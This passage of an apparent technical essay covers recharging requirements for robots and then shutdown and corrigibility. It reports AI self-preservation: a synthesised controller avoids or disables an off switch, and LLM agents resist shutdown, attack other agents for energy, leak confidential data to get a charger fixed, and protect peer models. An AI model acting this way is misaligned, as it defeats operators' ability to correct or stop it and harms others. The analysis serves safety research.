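Giving the robot 1 point per visit to a charger does not work. Suppose the robot must choose one of two routes permanently. Route A brings it to a charger every 10 steps, but has a 1% risk of stranding it at the start. Route B brings it to a charger every 1,000 steps with no risk. Route B is better for GF c, but the robot collects about 100 times as many points on route A. Moving γ closer to 1 does not help, because the points still measure how often the robot recharges.

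A second discount factor solves this problem. At the charger, the robot gets a reward of 1 − β, and the future counts β times as much. At every other step, it gets nothing and the future counts γ times as much. If the robot visits the charger every n steps, its value V there satisfies V = (1 − β) + βγⁿ⁻¹V, so

V = (1 − β) / (1 − βγⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose that each visit to the charger ends the run in success with probability 1 − β, and each step away from the charger ends it in failure with probability 1 − γ. V is then the probability that the run ends in success. Discounting thus adds an artificial risk of failure to every step away from the charger, and this risk must be small enough not to obscure the real risk.

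If β and γ are both close to 1, V is approximately 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r = (1 − γ)/(1 − β).

| r | Value of route A | Value of route B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.981 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.989 | 0.909 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9899 | 0.9901 |

The robot chooses route B only in the last row. Both discount factors must therefore approach 1, with γ approaching it faster than β. If β stayed fixed, a robot that recharged many times and then never again would still get a value close to 1.

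Reward methods by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues also have parameters of this kind. According to Yang and colleagues, both groups showed that some critical setting gives the best policy for the original formula, but this setting depends on the unknown probabilities. In the two-route example, if the risk on route A were 0.1% instead of 1%, r would have to be about ten times smaller, so a designer who doesn't know the risk cannot tell whether the chosen r is small enough.

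The same methods work for longer LTL formulas. The marked states of the formula's Büchi automaton then take the place of the charger.

A designer might prefer to keep the charging requirement as a rule and use rewards only for the work. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) show in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* that there may then be no best policy with finite memory. Suppose a robot must recharge once, at a time of its choice, and earns 10 points for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it recharges at step t, it earns 100 − 10 × 0.9ᵗ points in total, which is 96.5 for t = 10 and 99.9 for t = 50. Each delay increases the total, but if the robot delays forever, it breaks the rule. With a deadline, the best policy is to recharge at the last permitted moment. Wen and colleagues handle the general case by restricting the robot's learning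 to moves that a precomputed winning strategy allows, much like a shield.

### Averages and random deadlines

Maximising the long-run average reward avoids discounting. Alur and colleagues show that this works for goals such as reaching a charger once or never entering a pit. They use a reward machine, a finite automaton that sets the reward at each step based on what has happened so far. For reaching a charger, the reward is 0 before the first visit and 1 per step from then on. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the charger.

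Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine of this kind works for GF c in all environments. To be useful, the machine must give a higher average reward for always being at a charger than for never being there. But because it has only finitely many states, a robot that stays away long enough between visits gets an average reward arbitrarily close to that of a robot that never recharges. A policy with a 99.9% chance of charging permanently can then get a higher average reward than one that recharges rarely but with certainty, although the second is more likely to satisfy GF c. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for one particular set of states and actions could do better.

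The proof relies on gaps that are too long for the machine to track. If the designer knows that the robot can always recharge within 1,000 steps, a machine that counts to 1,000 can give 1 point for every step on which the robot is not overdue. This in effect replaces GF c with a deadline, and route B then averages 1 point while route A averages only 0.99.

Another approach changes the meaning of the formula. Yang and colleagues describe geometric LTL, a variant proposed by Littman and colleagues, which gives each temporal operator a random time limit. "Always" then means "until a random moment", so small differences in reliability still affect the score. Suppose the limit has a 0.001 chance of expiring after each trip. A robot that fails on one trip in 1,000 has a 50% chance of surviving until the limit expires, and one that fails on one trip in 10,000 has a 91% chance. Under ordinary "always",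 both would score 0. The geometric version is easier to learn from, but it describes a mission of about 1,000 trips instead of an endless one.

### Rewards for being able to return

All these rewards depend on what the robot does, whereas the retained-ability requirement depends on what it could do. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that ordinary Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot express such tasks. They call a task modal if its reward also depends on what is possible in the environment. One of their examples is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state.

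For example, a robot can stay at home or go to work in a workshop. It should get 1 point for each step of work and lose 10 for each step on which it has no way home. The workshop door opens from the inside in world 1 but not in world 2, so the robot should go to work in world 1 and stay at home in world 2.

One robot stays at home forever, and another goes to the workshop and works there forever. Each robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both worlds, because neither ever tries the door from the inside. An ordinary reward function must therefore rank the two policies the same way in both worlds, and that ranking is wrong in one of them. A reward that depends on the whole run would fail for the same reason.

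Skalse and Abate state that for any modal task in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies correctly. They also state that no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task is vacuous. This second claim is true by definition, because they call a task vacuous if such a reward exists. Applying it to a particular task requires showing that the task is not vacuous, which the workshop example does for the ability to return.

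The first part matters to anyone who has a map, because a designer with a map of the corridor can compute the 21 states with a negative margin and penalize entering any of them. Skalse and Abate object that this takes a lot of work and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. Their objection is good for a robot in an unknown building but weak for one in a warehouse whose layout its owner knows.

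Their proposed remedy is to let the robot learn how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start:

1. The side task pays 1 point whenever the robot enters the starting state, with a discount factor very close to 1.
2. The robot learns V₁(s), the most it could earn on the side task from each state s. It uses an off-policy method, which can learn about the best way home while the robot is doing something else.
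3. The reward for moving to a state s′ is the ordinary work reward multiplied by tanh(V₁(s′)). The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so work in a place with no way back earns nothing.

Skalse and Abate present this as a sketch and leave it to others to implement and test. They expect that the method can be proved to converge when there are few enough states and actions to list.

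The formula multiplies the work reward, so it creates the wrong incentive when that reward is negative. If the robot loses 1 point for every step, it loses nothing for a step in a place with no way back, which gives it a reason to get trapped. A designer could fix this by adding a constant that makes all work rewards positive.

The other weakness is that V₁ can be large even where the robot would probably not get back, because the side task gives a reward each time the robot enters the starting state. Suppose the start is six steps away, staying there counts as entering it again, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the return is certain to succeed, V₁ is about 95. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, V₁ is about 0.95, and the robot still gets 74% of its work reward. With the same 1% chance and a discount factor of 0.999, the robot gets nearly all of its work reward. If the side task ended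 at the first arrival, V₁ would be close to the probability of getting back, and the designer could set a threshold for it.

Even with these changes, the robot has to visit every state repeatedly for its estimates to converge. It would learn that a pit has no way out by falling into it many times. This is possible in a simulator but not with a single real robot, so the safe-exploration methods restrict where a robot may go while it is learning.

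## Should self-maintenance bind an agent that people may want to stop?

In the earlier examples, a robot that stopped permanently had failed. But people sometimes want a robot to stop permanently, because it has a fault, is doing damage or has no more work to do. A requirement that it keep itself running can then conflict with what they want.

One argument for making recharging a binding requirement is that an agent that runs out of power can do harm. A drone can fall on someone, and a robot can block a doorway. The agent also can't finish its task or respond to a recall, so letting the battery run out doesn't serve the task. And if recharging is only one reward among several, a learning agent may sacrifice it for the others, as the robot that chose route A did when it accepted a 1% risk of stranding to collect more points.

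The case against such a requirement comes from AI safety research. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a drive toward self-protection in advanced AI systems, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because most goals are harder to reach when it is switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also starts from the view that rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown, and it calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite them. If such incentives arise by default, an explicit duty to stay running adds to them.

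Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this argument needs further premises. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful. I think this is a good reply for an agent that weighs its goals against each other. It fails for an agent that has GF c as a hard requirement, because nothing can outweigh that requirement.

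### An off switch in cell 3

Suppose the operator of the corridor robot has an off switch that works only while the robot is in cell 3. Once the operator presses it, the robot stays there for good and draws no power. A synthesis algorithm treats the operator as part of the environment, so the controller must satisfy GF c whatever the operator does.

When the robot is in cell 3, the operator can prevent all further visits to the charger, and the robot must pass through cell 3 to get back from cells 4 to 6. The winning region therefore shrinks to the same 18 states as with the door that someone might keep shut. The calculation treats an instruction the same way as an obstacle, so every winning strategy keeps the robot out of cell 3, where the operator could intervene.

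If the robot must also keep visiting cell 5, no controller exists. If the robot can disable the switch from cell 2, controllers exist again, and all of them disable the switch before the robot enters cell 3. Resistance to shutdown therefore follows from GF c and the task, even though nobody wrote it into the specification.

The result holds even if the operator isn't hostile. If the operator presses the switch on one pass in a thousand, a robot that keeps passing through cell 3 is certain to be switched off eventually, so it satisfies GF c with probability 0.

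If the switch worked in every cell, the designer would discover the problem sooner. The operator could always prevent the next visit to the charger, so the winning region would be empty and the synthesis tool would report that no controller exists. The designer would then have to write an exception for stops. When the switch works only in cell 3 and there is no work beyond that cell, the tool returns a controller, and the designer may not notice that the controller avoids the operator.

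The three requirements differ in how they treat a robot that the operator has switched off at (3, 7):

| Requirement | Off for good | Off, but the operator can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| GF c | violated | violated if the operator never does |
| AG EF c | false | true |
| G (e ≥ d) | satisfied | satisfied |

The energy budget gives the robot no reason to avoid the switch, because the robot has 7 units, needs only 3, and uses none while off. If it kept drawing power while off, it would break the budget, as the robot halted by a monitor does, and a controller required to keep the budget would again avoid cell 3. AG EF c allows a stop that the operator can reverse, but the stronger condition ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F c does not, because the robot cannot restart itself.

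### Adding an exception for stops

One repair is GF c ∨ F off, which requires the robot either to recharge infinitely often or to be off eventually. The robot no longer has to avoid cell 3. But if it can switch itself off, it can satisfy the formula by doing so in its first step, even if the left side of the formula also requires it to work. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) treats this behaviour as an advantage, because an AI that sought shutdown and worked out how to escape human control would switch itself off instead of harming people. That may suit a dangerous system, but the owner of a warehouse robot wants it to work.

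The designer can instead require GF c only if the operator never requests a stop, written G ¬stop → GF c. Once a request arrives, this formula is true whatever the robot does, so the designer must add G (stop → X off) to make the robot switch off at the next step.

This version can reward the robot for provoking the request. Suppose its mission is GF c ∧ GF (cell = 6), which the battery cannot support, and the operator always requests a stop when the robot blocks a doorway. The robot can then satisfy the specification only by blocking the doorway, which makes the assumption false, just as the other robot did by parking across the exit of the dock. *Shutdown-seeking AI* discusses the related worry that an agent seeking shutdown would manipulate people into switching it off, and argues that the problem is not so serious.

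For agents that maximise rewards, the corresponding idea is utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. The usual way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown is to give it, when it is shut down, exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected. If the agent expects another 100 points, a shutdown reward of 90 gives it a reason to avoid the switch, and a reward of 110 gives it a reason to get someone to press it. The correct amount changes as the agent's expected reward changes.

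According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should want to preserve the switch but should not want to prevent or cause a press. Exact compensation addresses the aims of not preventing and not causing a press, but it may give the agent no reason to repair a broken switch. Soares and colleagues analysed several proposals, none of which met all the conditions they had set, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where three of the four authors worked.

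Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that generalizes the difficulty. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about having defied a request.

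Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to choose each available length about equally often and to collect as many coins as possible within it. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up the benefits of running longer. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, the agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100.

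This drawback is particularly relevant to recharging, which makes a run longer. If an empty battery counts as the end of a run, an agent that is neutral about how long a run lasts has no reason to recharge, so the designer needs a separate rule to make it do so.

### Ranking the stop request above recharging

A designer could rank G (stop → X off) first and GF c second. This ranking determines what the robot does after a request, but the robot can still satisfy both formulas by staying in cells 0 to 2, where no request can reach it. The ranking therefore also needs a requirement that protects the operator's access to the switch.

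*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utilities in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. In the one-round version, the agent can wait for approval, switch itself off, or act at once, which disables the switch. The first utility is 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, so it discourages the agent from both resisting shutdown and switching itself off. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy always waits and leaves the switch as likely to work as before.

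The fourth utility measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve side goals, and Nayebi mentions preserving the power supply only as a possible side goal. If the designer included it, recharging would rank below deference but above the task. The designer would have to choose the measure carefully, because this utility penalises changes in both directions. If it measured the battery's charge, it would penalise the robot as much for refilling the battery as for draining it. Measuring whether the robot can still reach a charger avoids this, because that value stays at 1 when the robot recharges.

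Always waiting for approval also uses energy. In the corridor, if each approval takes one step, the robot spends 2 units per cell and can go only as far as cell 2 and still return, instead of cell 5. A single approval for the whole trip would restore the range, but the operator would then have no say until the robot came back.

Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to agents that have learned the utilities imperfectly. As printed, the theorem covers only extremely short-sighted agents. It requires a safety margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is a bound on the reward per round. The margin is at most α₄, the weight of the fourth utility, while B is the sum of all the weighted utilities at their largest, which is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. The bound on the probability of failure contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ²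 + …, with one term per round. For γ = 0.1, this sum passes a billion after ten rounds, so the learned utilities would have to be almost perfect to keep the bound small.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that violates the conditions exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm that could check every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nayebi gives a randomised polynomial-time check for a limited number of steps. The impossibility result concerns arbitrary agents, such as one that an attacker has rewritten. The corridor robot and its environment have finitely many states, so an algorithm can check them even over an unlimited future.

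If an agent obeys every stop request, anyone who can send one can strand a robot in a doorway or bring down a drone, and no proof removes that danger. The designer can reduce it by checking who sent the request and by defining "stop" for a drone as landing. But the agent could also use each check as a reason to refuse a genuine request.

### Returning on request

The designer could also drop GF c and keep only the recall requirement, G (recall → F c), using the same request channel as the safe-return planners. The specification then no longer requires the robot to keep running for its own sake.

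An operator could recall the robot and then use the switch in cell 3 to turn it off on its way home, which would prevent it from reaching the charger, so a winning strategy still avoids cell 3. Changing the formula to G (recall → F (c ∨ off)) solves this, provided that only the operator can switch the robot off. Otherwise the robot could satisfy the formula by shutting itself down after each recall.

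A recall is also slower than a stop. If the robot is in cell 5 and has started to damage things, it needs five more steps to get home and may do more damage on the way. Recall works as a constraint on where the robot may go, but the operator still needs a separate off switch for emergencies.

### Language-model agents that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested agents run by eight language models on a 30 by 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An agent gains 50 units at an energy source and dies when its energy runs out. The agents receive an explanation of these rules and the possible actions, which include sharing energy and killing other agents for theirs, but no instruction to survive.

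In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents each attacked in 50%. Agents run by the other five models never attacked. When the instructions included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", the rate fell to 16.7% for GPT-4o and 0% for Flash but stayed at 50% for Pro.

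Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when told that the scenario was only a game. Another explanation is that this statement changed what the model took to be expected of it. The paper does not report the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which fits six trials per condition. If so, a difference between five attacks and one could be due to chance.

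In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and were told that they would have to cross poison, which would kill them soon after they stepped on it. Compliance fell from 100% on a safe route to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time but advanced only 6.7 cells on average, about half as far as on the safe route. They probably died before reaching the treasure. If so, the other agents lost nothing in the task by turning back, and their refusal is weak evidence that they put survival before the task.

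In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put a language model in charge of a real wheeled robot with a charging dock. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so it is unclear whether the low battery influenced either response.

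An accident during development inspired the test. The dock had failed and the battery was down to 19%. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, responded to repeated instructions to dock with pages of melodramatic text about its situation. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models.

### Survival drive or unclear instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested shutdown directly in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, running more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some interfered with the shutdown and carried on. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

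Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was worded to take priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that a newer model would replace them. The models also always complied when the request came after they had finished the task. Thorstad concludes that the original results are not strong evidence that models resist when both the request and its reasons are clear.

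The DeepMind results are evidence against a separate survival drive in these models, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on one. It requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, and the experiments show that an unfinished task can be enough for a model to resist shutdown. GF c is a task that is never finished, so any request to stop would interrupt it.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model controlling a robot dog that patrolled a room with a shutdown button, a task with no natural end. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero. Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the behaviour can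 occur outside simulation.

Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, more often when they knew that others were present. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns from human writing, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival, so a rule about the agent's own off switch would not cover this behaviour.
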